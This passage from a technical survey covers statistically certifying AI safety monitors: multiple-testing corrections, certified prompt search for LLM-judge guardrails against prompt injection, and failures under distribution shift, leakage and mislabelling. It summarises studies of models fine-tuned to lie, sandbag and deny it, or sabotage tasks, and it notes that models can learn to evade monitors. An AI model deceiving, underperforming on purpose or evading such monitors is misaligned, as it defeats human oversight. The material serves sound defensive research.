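| 0.3 | 25 | 0.004 | Certified | Certified |
| 0.4 | 31 | 0.063 | Certified | Not certified |
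| 0.5 | 38 | 0.40 | Stop | Not certified |

Testing in order lets the team use a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.3, which means fewer false alarms. It needs no correction because the team can certify a threshold whose true miss rate is above the limit only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%. If it fails, the team can't certify it or any later threshold. *Testing for a treatment effect in a selected subgroup* applies the same logic to a drug whose benefit grows with the level of some biomarker. The paper's procedure tests patients with the highest levels first and works downwards.

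The testing order can't depend on the certification data, which is a problem for prompts and architectures because they have no natural order. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) solves this by using one part of the data to rank the settings and another part to test them in that order. A monitor team could rank candidates by their selection scores and then test them on separate certification data. The team would test the top candidate at the full 10% level, no matter how many candidates it had ranked. But if that candidate failed, the team would have to stop, even if the second candidate would have passed.

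Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, each with a share of δ. A team with 100 probes and 1,000 thresholds for each can give each probe a 0.1% level and test its thresholds in order, so it corrects for 100 tests instead of 100,000.

A team can set limits on both error rates by certifying a setting only if it passes a test for each. An experiment in *Learn then Test* did something similar with a detector for images unlike those a classifier had been trained on. The detector could flag at most 5% of ordinary images, and the classifier's set of possible labels could omit the right one for at most 1% of the images the detector didn't flag. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the chosen settings broke a limit about 10% of the time, which was the maximum δ allowed.

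*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) jointly certifies two thresholds for a language model that judges answers and sends uncertain cases to a second evaluation mode. The error rate among accepted verdicts stayed within its limit in every configuration tested. A probe that passes uncertain transcripts to a language model has the same structure.

### What a search costs in data

The upper bound on the miss rate is simplest to calculate when a monitor misses nothing in n trials. It is then 1 − β^(1/n), where β is the permitted error. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses this formula to show that 29, 299 and 2,995 trials without a failure bring the 95% bound below 10%, 1% and 0.1%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts the 95% bound at about 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that the full formula, unlike the shortcut, works at any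 confidence level.

After a Bonferroni correction for N candidates, the number of harmful transcripts needed is

n = ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − α), rounded up.

The table gives this number for 90% confidence, assuming that the chosen candidate misses nothing.

| Maximum miss rate | 1 candidate | 20 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 51 | 66 | 88 |
| 1% | 230 | 528 | 688 | 917 |
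| 0.1% | 2,302 | 5,296 | 6,905 | 9,206 |

The number of transcripts needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% catches each harmful transcript with probability 0.99, so its chance of catching all of them shrinks by 1% with every transcript added. After 230 transcripts, that chance is just under 10%. With ten times as many candidates, each one's chance of passing by luck has to be ten times smaller, which takes another 229 transcripts or so. Going from one candidate to 1,000 therefore quadruples the data needed, whereas making the miss-rate limit ten times stricter multiplies it by about ten.

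These figures are minimums because even good monitors miss some attacks. With one candidate and a 1% limit, the team needs 388 transcripts if the monitor misses one and 531 if it misses two. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would have no misses in 230 transcripts only 32% of the time, and in 917 transcripts only 1% of the time. A team should therefore plan for some misses and collect well over the minimum.

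Teams usually have far fewer harmful transcripts than harmless ones, so the miss rate is harder to bound tightly than the false positive rate. With 200 harmful transcripts, a team that searched 100 candidates can't certify a miss rate below 3.4%, even if the winner catches all of them. If the winner flags 100 of 10,000 harmless transcripts, the corrected 90% bound on its false positive rate is about 1.35%. That is 0.35 points above the measured rate, compared with nearly nine points for the miss rate in the example.

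The results of Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that a handful of examples of misalignment may be enough to train a useful probe, but that few aren't enough to certify one. If a probe caught all of ten such examples, the 90% upper bound on its miss rate would still be 21%. Generating more examples with a language model doesn't solve this. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that some of the spam messages a model had written to enlarge their training data were highly similar. Testing a monitor on 50 versions of one message provides little more information than testing it on the original, but the formula would treat them as 50 independent tests.

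Human-written attacks have the same problem if they come in families. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies these bounds to tests of whether a language model produces harmful outputs. It adjusts for related prompts with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. In the earlier example of 1,000 harmful transcripts in 50 families of 20, with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 4.8. The transcripts are therefore equivalent to about 208 independent ones, too few to certify a 1% miss rate for even a single candidate.

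Kaur treats this as an approximation and advises against putting the reduced number into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials. It is better to report the ordinary bound alongside one from a model that allows for the correlation, such as the beta-binomial. Kaur also warns that a hundred attempts by one expert count as a single trial if the expert adjusts each attempt in light of the last.

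### Certified prompts for language-model monitors

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, chose prompts for language models by upper bounds on their risk instead of by average performance. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, tested this form of certification on monitors in which a general-purpose language model reads a transcript and answers BLOCK or ALLOW. Such a monitor often provides no score, so the developer has no threshold to adjust and can only change the prompt. The paper offers two ways to search for the prompt that blocks the fewest harmless transcripts while keeping the miss rate below a limit.

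#### CPS, a fixed pool of prompts

CPS writes all its prompts before it touches the certification data:

1. Draw 20 random samples from the training data and run GEPA, the prompt-rewriting tool, on each. This gives a pool of 20 prompts.
2. Count each prompt's misses on the harmful certification transcripts, and calculate its Clopper–Pearson bound with the permitted error divided by 20.
3. Keep the prompts whose bound is no higher than the limit.
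4. Of these, choose the one that blocks the fewest harmless certification transcripts. If none passed, return nothing.

This is Learn-then-Test with the Bonferroni correction. It is stricter when there are fewer harmful transcripts to certify on. The smallest prompt-injection dataset had 149 harmful certification transcripts, so to meet a 10% limit, a prompt could miss at most five of them, or 3.4%. On the larger dataset, which had 903, it could miss at most 67, or 7.4%.

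The guarantee for harmless transcripts is much weaker. With 897 of them and 20 prompts, the theory guarantees with 90% confidence only that the chosen prompt's false positive rate is within about 12 percentage points of the best certified prompt's.

#### CRISP, an adaptive search

CPS can fail because its pool contains no prompt that misses few enough attacks. CRISP instead writes new prompts using earlier certification results. In each of 20 rounds, a language model rewrites up to two prompts. It takes the certified prompt that blocks the fewest harmless training examples and tries to make it more permissive. It also takes the uncertified prompt with the fewest training misses and tries to make it stricter. Each rewrite uses up to six training examples, half of which the prompt got wrong.

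Because each new prompt depends on earlier results, the Bonferroni correction for a fixed list no longer applies. CRISP uses Guess-and-Check, a relative of the reusable holdout that Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, developed. In CRISP's version, a program handles each new prompt as follows:

1. Guess. Calculate the upper bound on the miss rate from the training data. If it is above the limit, reject the prompt without looking at the certification data.
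2. Check. Otherwise, calculate the same bound from the certification data. If this is lower than the training bound, release the training bound. The search learns only that the guess passed.
3. If the check fails, release the certification miss rate, rounded down to a coarse grid, plus a safety margin. If no grid would give a valid bound, end the search.

The search can react only to what the program releases, so one could in principle list every sequence of answers the program might give and every prompt that would follow. Guess-and-Check divides the permitted 10% error among all these possible searches, much as Bonferroni divides it among candidates. A failed check adds many more possible searches than a passed one, because it could release any value on the grid, while a passed check has only one possible answer.

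A long run of passes moderately tightens the standard for the next prompt. After 20 passed checks, the next prompt must meet the same standard as one from a fixed list of about 1,200. If one of those 20 checks had failed and its result had been released on a grid of 20 values, the permitted error for the next prompt would be another 1,600 times smaller. The amount of data required would then nearly double, even though it grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks.

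Small training sets also limit CRISP, because a prompt must first meet the miss-rate limit on the training data. The smallest prompt-injection dataset had 58 harmful training examples. According to the paper's formula, CRISP could make at most four checks on that dataset at a 10% limit. After that, even a prompt that missed none of the training examples would have a training bound above 10%.

In the original experiments, Rogers and colleagues asked up to 40,000 questions of one dataset, some designed to cause overfitting. Guess-and-Check could answer roughly 100 times as many questions as the best earlier guarantee allowed for the same method of adding noise. But it needed at least about 2,000 data points to beat simple baselines, such as using a fresh slice of data for every question. CRISP uses far fewer questions, at most 41, but none of its certification sets had more than 903 harmful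 transcripts.

#### Results

Jawad and colleagues used four datasets. BIPIA contains documents with hidden instructions, and Deepset contains direct prompt injections and jailbreaks. The other two test whether a monitor detects that a model's reply reveals its confidential system prompt or someone's private information. They split each dataset at random into 20% for training, 60% for certification and 20% for a final test, and used a 90% confidence level throughout.

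The prompt injection experiments used two models as the monitor, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.4-mini, with limits of 10%, 20% and 30%. Each cell in the table gives the miss rate and then the false positive rate on the test data.

| Dataset and monitor | Limit | CPS | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, gpt-4o-mini | 10% | 6% / 16% | 2% / 42% |
| | 20% | 12% / 14% | 11% / 14% |
| | 30% | 25% / 12% | 20% / 14% |
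| BIPIA, gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | None certified | 1% / 22% |
| | 20% | None certified | 14% / 15% |
| | 30% | 17% / 14% | 18% / 11% |
| Deepset, gpt-4o-mini | 10% | None certified | 2% / 17% |
| | 20% | 5% / 3% | 13% / 5% |
| | 30% | 16% / 4% | 11% / 4% |
| Deepset, gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | None certified | 4% / 6% |
| | 20% | 9% / 1% | 5% / 1% |
| | 30% | 15% / 0% | 9% / 0% |

CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 settings, and CPS did so in 8. Every certified prompt stayed within its miss rate limit on the test data. The prompts for the two output tasks, which the paper tested only with gpt-5.4-mini and a 30% limit, also stayed within the limit. On leaked system prompts, CPS missed 21% with a 22% false positive rate, and CRISP missed 8% with a 40% false positive rate. On private information, CPS missed 15% with a 3% false positive rate, and CRISP missed 22% with a 4% false positive rate.

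Meeting a strict limit could mean blocking many harmless documents. With gpt-4o-mini on BIPIA, CRISP met the 10% limit by blocking 42% of them, which few operators would accept. CPS met the same limit while blocking 16%, so the adaptive search isn't always better when both succeed. Even the strictest limit lets up to one attack in ten through. Lack of data wasn't the only obstacle to certifying a lower limit. With 903 harmful certification transcripts, CPS could have certified a limit of about 0.6% on BIPIA if any of its prompts had caught every attack, but none did.

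Certified prompts did about as well as the alternatives. On BIPIA with gpt-4o-mini, the starting prompt missed 60% of attacks, and GEPA alone missed 33% with a false positive rate of 10%. PIGuard, a classifier fine-tuned to detect prompt injection, missed 15% with a false positive rate of 14%, which is close to the certified prompts' results at the 20% limit.

Test results on a single split are limited evidence for the guarantee, because the settings share data and the Deepset test set has only 55 attacks. Jawad and colleagues therefore drew 50 new splits of BIPIA and reran CRISP on each with gpt-4o-mini. At a 20% limit, it certified a prompt in 49 splits, and all 49 met the limit. At a 30% limit, all 50 splits met it. The guarantee would have allowed about five failures in each case. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, around half of the limits, so CRISP was stricter than necessary and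 probably blocked some harmless documents as a result. One likely reason is that each split had only 120 harmful training examples, and CRISP rejects any prompt whose miss-rate bound on those examples exceeds the limit.

The experiments don't show that CRISP succeeded because it was adaptive, because its prompts were also written with a different goal. GEPA wrote the CPS pool to maximise average accuracy, while half of CRISP's rewrites aimed directly at reducing misses. A fixed pool of prompts written to miss fewer attacks might have closed much of the gap. Most of CRISP's improvement also came early. In a longer run on BIPIA with gpt-5.4-mini and a 20% limit, CRISP had a certified prompt after the first rewrite, though that prompt blocked half of the harmless test documents. By round 10, the chosen prompt blocked 17%, and CRISP still chose it after 30 more rounds.

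A team with few harmful transcripts can choose one prompt without using the certification data, then test only that prompt on it. The paper doesn't include this simpler option in its comparison. On Deepset, the prompt could miss up to nine of the 149 attacks and still meet a 10% limit, compared with five for a prompt from the pool of 20. However, the team can't fall back on another prompt if the first one fails.

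All these guarantees assume that the certification transcripts and those the monitor will process in use are independent draws from one distribution. The random splits made this approximately true in the experiments. The paper removed exact duplicates but didn't keep related attacks in the same split, so the test data may contain close relatives of the certification data. A different mix of attacks or users, or an update to the model that serves as the monitor, can invalidate the certificate. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who adapt to get past the monitor.

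## Errors that corrections for selection do not remove

The corrections for luck all estimate how a monitor would perform on more data of the same kind as the selection set. Suppose a team selects the best of 100 candidate monitors and keeps its threshold fixed. The monitor detects 87% of the harmful transcripts in the selection set, 80% of 200 fresh harmful transcripts from the same source, and only 60% of 200 transcripts from an attack family that the team never used in development.

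The first drop (7 points) comes from selection, and the second (20 points) comes from distribution shift, a difference between the data used in development and the data the monitor sees in use. A perfect correction for selection would have given 80%, so a team relying on it would still overestimate the detection rate for the new attacks by 20 points.

The 20-point drop has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the shift is clearly real. The 7-point drop has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so the effect of selection may be anywhere from almost zero to 14 points.

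The new attacks may be unfamiliar to the monitor or simply harder to detect. The team can find out which by retraining the same design with some attacks from the new family added to the training data, then testing it on the rest. If it then detects 76%, about 16 points of the 20-point drop came from unfamiliarity and four from difficulty.

Three other problems can distort the results, and each needs its own comparison.

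| Cause | How it shows | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The winner does worse on fresh data from the same source | Selection set and sealed test set |
| Distribution shift | The sealed score holds up, but the monitor does worse on a new source | Sealed test set and whole families or datasets left out of development |
| Leakage | The score falls when the team removes transcripts related to the training data | The same test with and without those transcripts |
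| Wrong or ambiguous labels | The monitor's apparent errors cluster where labellers disagree | Original labels and new labels for a random sample, made without seeing the monitor's scores |
| Adversaries | Detection falls as attackers learn what the monitor flags | Equally skilled attackers with and without feedback from the monitor |

### Distribution shift

*When Benchmarks Lie* makes nearly the same comparison on real data, using linear probes that detect malicious prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probes had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on separate test data from six of the same datasets. When the study left each of 17 datasets out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Selection can't explain this drop, because the probes did just as well on new data from the same sources. Some of the drop may come from pooling, since the 0.912 combines scores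 from 17 separately trained probes whose scales may differ.

Accuracy at a fixed threshold also fell, by between 1 and 25 points on the six datasets with separate test data. On one of these, which consists entirely of harmless company emails, the false positive rate was 0.8% when the training data included other emails from the same collection and 17.4% when it didn't. An operator who moved such a probe to a new source of harmless text could get about 20 times as many false alarms as expected.

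Part of the problem may be that 11 of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could score well by identifying which dataset an example came from. A classifier trained to do this was right 96.6% of the time. The study tried seven standard remedies, which changed average accuracy on the left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) split one collection of jailbreak prompts in two ways. On a random split, a classifier based on word frequencies came within one point of a fine-tuned language model's F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. When they trained on four sources and tested on five others, every word-frequency classifier scored below 0.43. With no false alarms, a score of 0.43 means detecting only about 27% of the harmful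 prompts, which made up 97% of that test set. A team using only the random split would have had no warning of these low scores.

#### Deception probes on new kinds of lie

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) studied probes trained on simple facts that a model stated when instructed to be honest or deceptive. The standard version averaged an AUROC of 0.689 on ten other deception datasets and did worse than guessing on one of them, scoring 0.374. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the two classes, although these high scores may also reflect shortcuts specific to each dataset.

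In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared lies requested by a prompt with lies by models fine-tuned to conceal a behaviour. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest answers that it passes. For three detectors based on activations or answer probabilities, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on those by fine-tuned models.

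Much of the loss in accuracy came from poorly placed thresholds. One probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, but its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary chatbot replies no longer separated them well. A team can reset a threshold using harmless examples from the new setting, whereas fixing poor ranking requires a better probe.

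A coding error can also produce the wrong threshold. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code for an earlier deception probe set its threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each reply. Correcting this reduced the probe's detection rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

They also tested whether fine-tuning itself made lies harder to detect. Some of their fine-tuned models assumed the user was a woman, or a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. They compared these with the original models, prompted to behave the same way. A probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted models, so fine-tuning probably caused its failures on the fine-tuned ones. The other two detectors were near chance even on the prompted models, which suggests that this type of lie was enough to defeat them without fine-tuning.

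More varied training data may help. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, and the probes kept getting better results on sabotage by AI agents as the training set grew. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena. They also tested their probes on seven of Cooney and colleagues' fine-tuned models and one of their own. The probes scored between 90% and 99.7% on five of these models, 81% and 83% on two, and 63% on one.

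This is good evidence that probes don't always transfer poorly. But on the fine-tuned models, comparing the model's own probabilities of admitting and denying a lie did about as well as the probe (median 91.3% against 90.8%), so the larger training set may not explain the better results there. In the sabotage tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each threshold using harmless steps from the same benchmark, so the detection rates don't show whether a threshold chosen elsewhere would still work. They warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. The TrojAI detectors similarly transferred poorly to other rounds.

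### Leakage and contamination

Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into training. Researchers usually call it contamination when the test data end up in the large body of text used to train a language model.

Leakage can hide the effect of selection and exaggerate the effect of shift. Suppose 40 of the 200 fresh transcripts in the example are near copies of training transcripts, and the monitor catches all of them. It caught 120 of the other 160, or 75%, compared with 80% of all 200. Five of the 20 points that the team attributed to shift are therefore due to leakage.

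*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a benchmark of guardrails (monitors that screen prompts to language models), removes duplicates within and across datasets and keeps nine datasets entirely out of training. Majhi and colleagues checked their random split for identical prompts, but that check misses reworded copies, so some of the difference between their two splits may be due to leakage.

Leakage can occur even when the training and test sets share no prompts. Beyer and colleagues point out that a model trained to resist attacks looks more robust when researchers test it on prompts similar to those in its training. They recommend that datasets come with fixed, separate training and evaluation splits, and that maintainers regularly release new test sets, for example every quarter.

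#### Guardrails on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails from companies and research groups on 1,445 prompts. About 1,300 came from public datasets, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was only 33.8%.

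These accuracies aren't directly comparable, because about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through would score much higher on the public set. The published totals allow a rough estimate of detection rates, assuming that each guardrail is equally accurate on harmless prompts in both sets.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated detection, public | Estimated detection, new |
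|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Qwen3Guard's loss of about 60 points is real. LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but its detection rate hardly changed. Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, and names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best because its accuracy fell least. Its accuracy fell so little partly because its detection rate held up, and partly because it misjudges a third of harmless prompts and so gained less from the many harmless prompts in the public set.

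Selection can explain very little of Qwen3Guard's drop. Its public score has a standard error of 0.8 points, so choosing the best of ten equally good guardrails would inflate it by about 1.2 points. If its developers had also used the same prompts to pick it from 1,000 equally good versions, that would add about 2.6 points. Adaptive reuse could add more, but probably not close to 60 points.

Contamination and harder prompts are both plausible explanations for the lower detection rates on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard's training data may have included the public prompts or similar ones. Young also wrote the new prompts to be less openly harmful, and acknowledges a possible bias towards prompts expected to succeed. The guardrails that did best on the public prompts had the largest drops, as we would expect from contamination. Harder prompts could produce the same pattern, because guardrails that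 already missed half or more of the public attacks had less room to fall.

Young concludes that the data can't settle the question. A third set of new prompts, written to be as openly harmful as the public ones, could settle it. If Qwen3Guard caught about 91% of those, contamination would explain little of the loss. Recht and colleagues made a similar comparison when they rebuilt the ImageNet test set.

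### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Scoring a monitor on fresh data doesn't reveal labelling errors if the same rule produced the fresh labels. Suppose 20 of 200 transcripts labelled as deceptive are really honest role-play. A monitor that flags only the real lies scores 90% on these transcripts, while one that also flags the role-play scores 100%. The team would choose the worse monitor, and a sealed test set with the same errors would support that choice.

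Labels for harm can be ambiguous too. Beyer and colleagues note that AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe three ways in which a label can go wrong:

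- The behaviour may be a reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned to respond to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything.
- The model may be role-playing. A benchmark prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a guard hiding a security breach from the president. The model denied the breach but also described the guard's posture and voice, as if writing fiction. The benchmark would label the reply dishonest.
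- The prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to make it drop the claim. The claim is false, but the model may not have been lying.

One workaround is to label a transcript as deceptive only if the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. But this labels deceptive transcripts as honest when the reasoning doesn't state that intention, and a detector could score well just by recognising talk of deception.

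Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by labelling statements that the model believes to be false. Most of their training examples contradict something established earlier in the transcript, so the labels don't depend on a particular model's beliefs. They estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong, but they measured this against another language model's judgement, so the estimate misses any wrong labels that the other model also accepts.

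Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to hide. For their own models, they kept only replies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. They then tested whether the models applied some of those beliefs to unfamiliar tasks, such as a French translation whose grammar depends on the user's gender. Models trained to believe the user was a particular gender used that gender in 60% or 78% of cases, depending on the base model.

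Researchers can confirm what a model believes only if some method already reveals it, so their test set may leave out the lies that are hardest to detect. The test set also favours monitors that use the same evidence the researchers used. A language model that read the tested model's reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these lies, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to choose them.

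A poor result may therefore mean that the label is wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained the 63% score on a model trained to underperform at mathematics and deny it. Their follow-up tests suggested that the model often didn't believe it was underperforming, and the probe scored 93% once the transcript contained an example of the behaviour. Wrong labels are a plausible explanation, but checking labels only where a probe fails carries the same risk as rechecking only a monitor's misses.

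#### Harm without deception

Even perfect labels for deception leave out models that do harm without lying. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026), two models learned to give hostile replies to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" gave only the hostile reply, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification presenting hostility as a way to protect the user. The Liar was hostile in 97% of cases and the Fanatic in 95%. In the middle layers of Mistral 7B, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. A second probe, applied after each model had written its response, flagged the Liar 100% of the time and the Fanatic 0%.

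Haralambiev argues that probes detect a conflict between what a model believes and what it does, and that the Fanatic has no such conflict. The experiment supports this explanation only weakly. The first probe also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time. On the second probe's scale, 0 is typical of deception and 1 of honesty, but the Fanatic scored about 10. A score this far outside that range suggests that the Fanatic's justifications produced activations unlike any the probe was calibrated on, which would be ordinary distribution shift.

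Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can detect such a model if its trigger is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. Questions about weight are far simpler, so the proof doesn't explain the experiment. A monitor that read the replies could easily have detected the hostility. A team worried about harmful actions should therefore label and test for those actions, not only for lies.

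### Adversaries who respond to the monitor

A fixed test set can't show what attackers will do once they learn which attempts get through. Attackers benefit from selection just as developers do, because they can try many attacks and keep the best. If a monitor catches 99% of attempts and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. The miss rate per attempt can greatly understate how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

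A team can isolate the effect of adaptation by giving two equally skilled groups of testers the same amount of time and telling only one group which attempts the monitor flagged. Archived attacks can't be used to measure this effect, even if they come from a family new to the monitor. *When Benchmarks Lie* makes the same distinction and cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

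The monitored model can also become an adversary if its training rewards outputs that pass the monitor, because it may learn to evade the monitor without anyone intending it. Cooney and colleagues didn't train their models against the detectors, so the detectors' scores, though already low, may overstate how well they would work on a model trained to pass them. The researchers suggest contests in which one team trains models to lie and another tries to detect the lies.

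### Choosing shifted test sets in advance

A team can undo the benefit of testing on new attacks by choosing which results to report. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of the earlier attacks, and the team tests it on ten new families with 50 transcripts each. The monitor's true detection rates on these families average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and sampling error adds about 7 points of noise to each family's score. The highest of the ten scores will be about 79% on average, so if the team reported only that family, the detection rate would appear to fall by one point instead of 20. Part of the high score is real, because that family's attacks are easier to detect, but an operator can't choose to receive only easy attacks.

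Choosing a different probe for each test set causes a similar problem. Natarajan and colleagues reached an average AUROC of 0.797 by picking the best of their specialised probes for each dataset after seeing the results. A single probe chosen on 150 separate validation examples averaged 0.721. The higher figure is what a team could achieve if it already knew which probe suited each kind of deception.

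Some of the difference between probes is real. A probe chosen on a random half of a dataset ranked first of 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Both halves came from the same dataset, so this checks whether the choice was luck, not whether it transfers to new data. On artificial datasets made for 16 known types of deception, the probe designed for each type ranked in the top three in only half the cases, so knowing the threat in advance helps but doesn't reliably identify the best probe.

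A team may also be tempted to report each dataset's result from whichever setting did best on it. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, reading the activations at one position in the prompt caught 43% of the attacks in one dataset and 71% in another. Reading them at a different position caught 65% and 29%. A team that reported the better result for each dataset would claim 65% and 71%, but neither setting achieved both.

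To avoid these choices, a team can fix its shifted tests before it scores any candidate:

1. List the ways in which real use may differ from the development data, such as new attack families, other languages, longer transcripts and different harmless traffic.
2. From the groups made when splitting the data, draw the test families at random, or use a fixed rule such as taking the newest.
3. Set aside some of the remaining families for choosing between candidates, so that the test families play no part in the choice.
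4. Write down the metric and the rule for setting the threshold, using only development data.
5. Score the chosen monitor once on every test family, and report all the results, including the worst.

A team with too few families to set any aside can leave each one out of training in turn and test on it. This stops the team from picking a test family that gives good results, but only if it doesn't use the results to choose a design. *When Benchmarks Lie* chose each model's layer by average accuracy on the left-out datasets, which may have raised the reported results slightly.

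The number of families matters more than the number of transcripts in each. With the ten families in the example, the average detection rate has a standard error of about 3.8 points. Collecting ten times as many transcripts per family would reduce it only to 3.2, while doubling the number of families would reduce it to 2.7.

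## Reporting a monitor and judging a report

Reports on a new monitor usually give its score but nothing about the rejected candidates, so readers can't correct the score for luck. López de Prado and Lewis list six quantities used to calculate a deflated Sharpe ratio. Readers can get four of them from the winning strategy's record, but not the effective number of trials or the variance of the Sharpe ratios across those trials, because these two describe the search. A team reporting on a monitor therefore has to supply the equivalent facts about its own search.

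### A one-line claim and a full report

The team with 100 equal candidates might announce: "Our new monitor detects 87% of harmful transcripts at a 1% false positive rate, up from 80%." The team did measure these figures, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the new monitor is no better than the old one. The table gives a full report of the same hypothetical search.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
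| Candidates | 100 probes: five layers, four ways of combining token scores, five seeds |
| Trials | 100, including every probe the team abandoned |
| Selection rule | Highest detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
| Adaptive reuse | None: the team listed all 100 probes before scoring any |
| Selection set | 200 harmful transcripts, with thresholds from 10,000 separate harmless ones |
| All scores | Lowest 73%, median 80%, runner-up 86%, winner 87%, standard deviation 3.0 points |
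| Winner's corrected score | 81%, by shrinkage towards the average |
| Sealed test set | 200 harmful transcripts, opened once |
| Sealed score at 1% false positives | 80% (95% interval 74% to 85%) |
| Sealed score at 0.1% false positives | 58% (51% to 65%) |
| Lead over the old monitor on the sealed set | 0.5 points, with a standard error of 4.0 |
| Attack family left out of development | 60% of 200 transcripts (53% to 67%) |
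| Decision rule, written in advance | Replace the old monitor if the sealed lead exceeds two standard errors |
| Decision | Keep the old monitor |

If the team had opened the sealed set more than once, it would need to list each occasion, every score and any changes it made afterwards.

The raw and corrected scores belong side by side because the gap between them shows how much the search contributed to the raw score. quinfer recommends the same for trading strategies and gives a simulated example with 200 worthless ones, in which the best strategy's probability of having a true Sharpe ratio above zero fell from 99% to 49% after correction.

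A report should give detection rates at more than one false positive rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979 and detected 56.8% of cases at a 2% false positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. A report should also state the unit used for each rate. *AgentDecept* counted false positives per turn and detections per trajectory (a full run by an agent). If turns were independent, a 1% false positive rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 18% of harmless 20-turn trajectories.

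Very low false alarm rates need extra caution because they are estimated from few false alarms. With 10,000 harmless transcripts, a threshold set for a 0.1% rate depends on about ten, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

### Disclosing discarded trials

Finance researchers have argued for this kind of disclosure for years. *A Data Science Solution to the Multiple-Testing Crisis in Financial Research* (2019) says the key to the problem is disclosing the discarded results. It uses the trials behind a real investment strategy to estimate that strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio, which an outsider with only the winning backtest could not have estimated. quinfer quotes López de Prado's rule that every backtest result should be reported with all the trials that went into producing it.

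LeCompte's *False Discovery Iceberg in Finance Research?* summarises a newer argument by López de Prado and Fabozzi (2026) that published test statistics can't reveal the share of false discoveries when the statistics came from an unreported search. The argument challenges estimates such as Chen's that most stock predictors are real. Chen's limit on false findings assumes that a worthless predictor passes the usual test 5% of the time, but it passes more often if researchers try many versions and publish the best. The size of the increase depends on the number of versions tried, which López de Prado and Fabozzi also have to model. A reader of a monitor study has even less evidence, because the study publishes one winner instead of hundreds of t-ratios.

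CXO Advisory's *Maintaining a Research Graveyard?* describes simulations by Alex Vidovich (2026) on data with no signal. Testing one version of a strategy produced a false discovery 2.3% of the time. Taking the best of 20 versions raised this to 37%, and the best of 100 to 90%. These are the rates for independent tests, so searching over similar versions would raise the rate less. Correcting for the number of versions cut the rate for the best of 20 to 0.4%. This is well below the 2.3% for a single test, so the correction was stricter than necessary and would also reject some good strategies.

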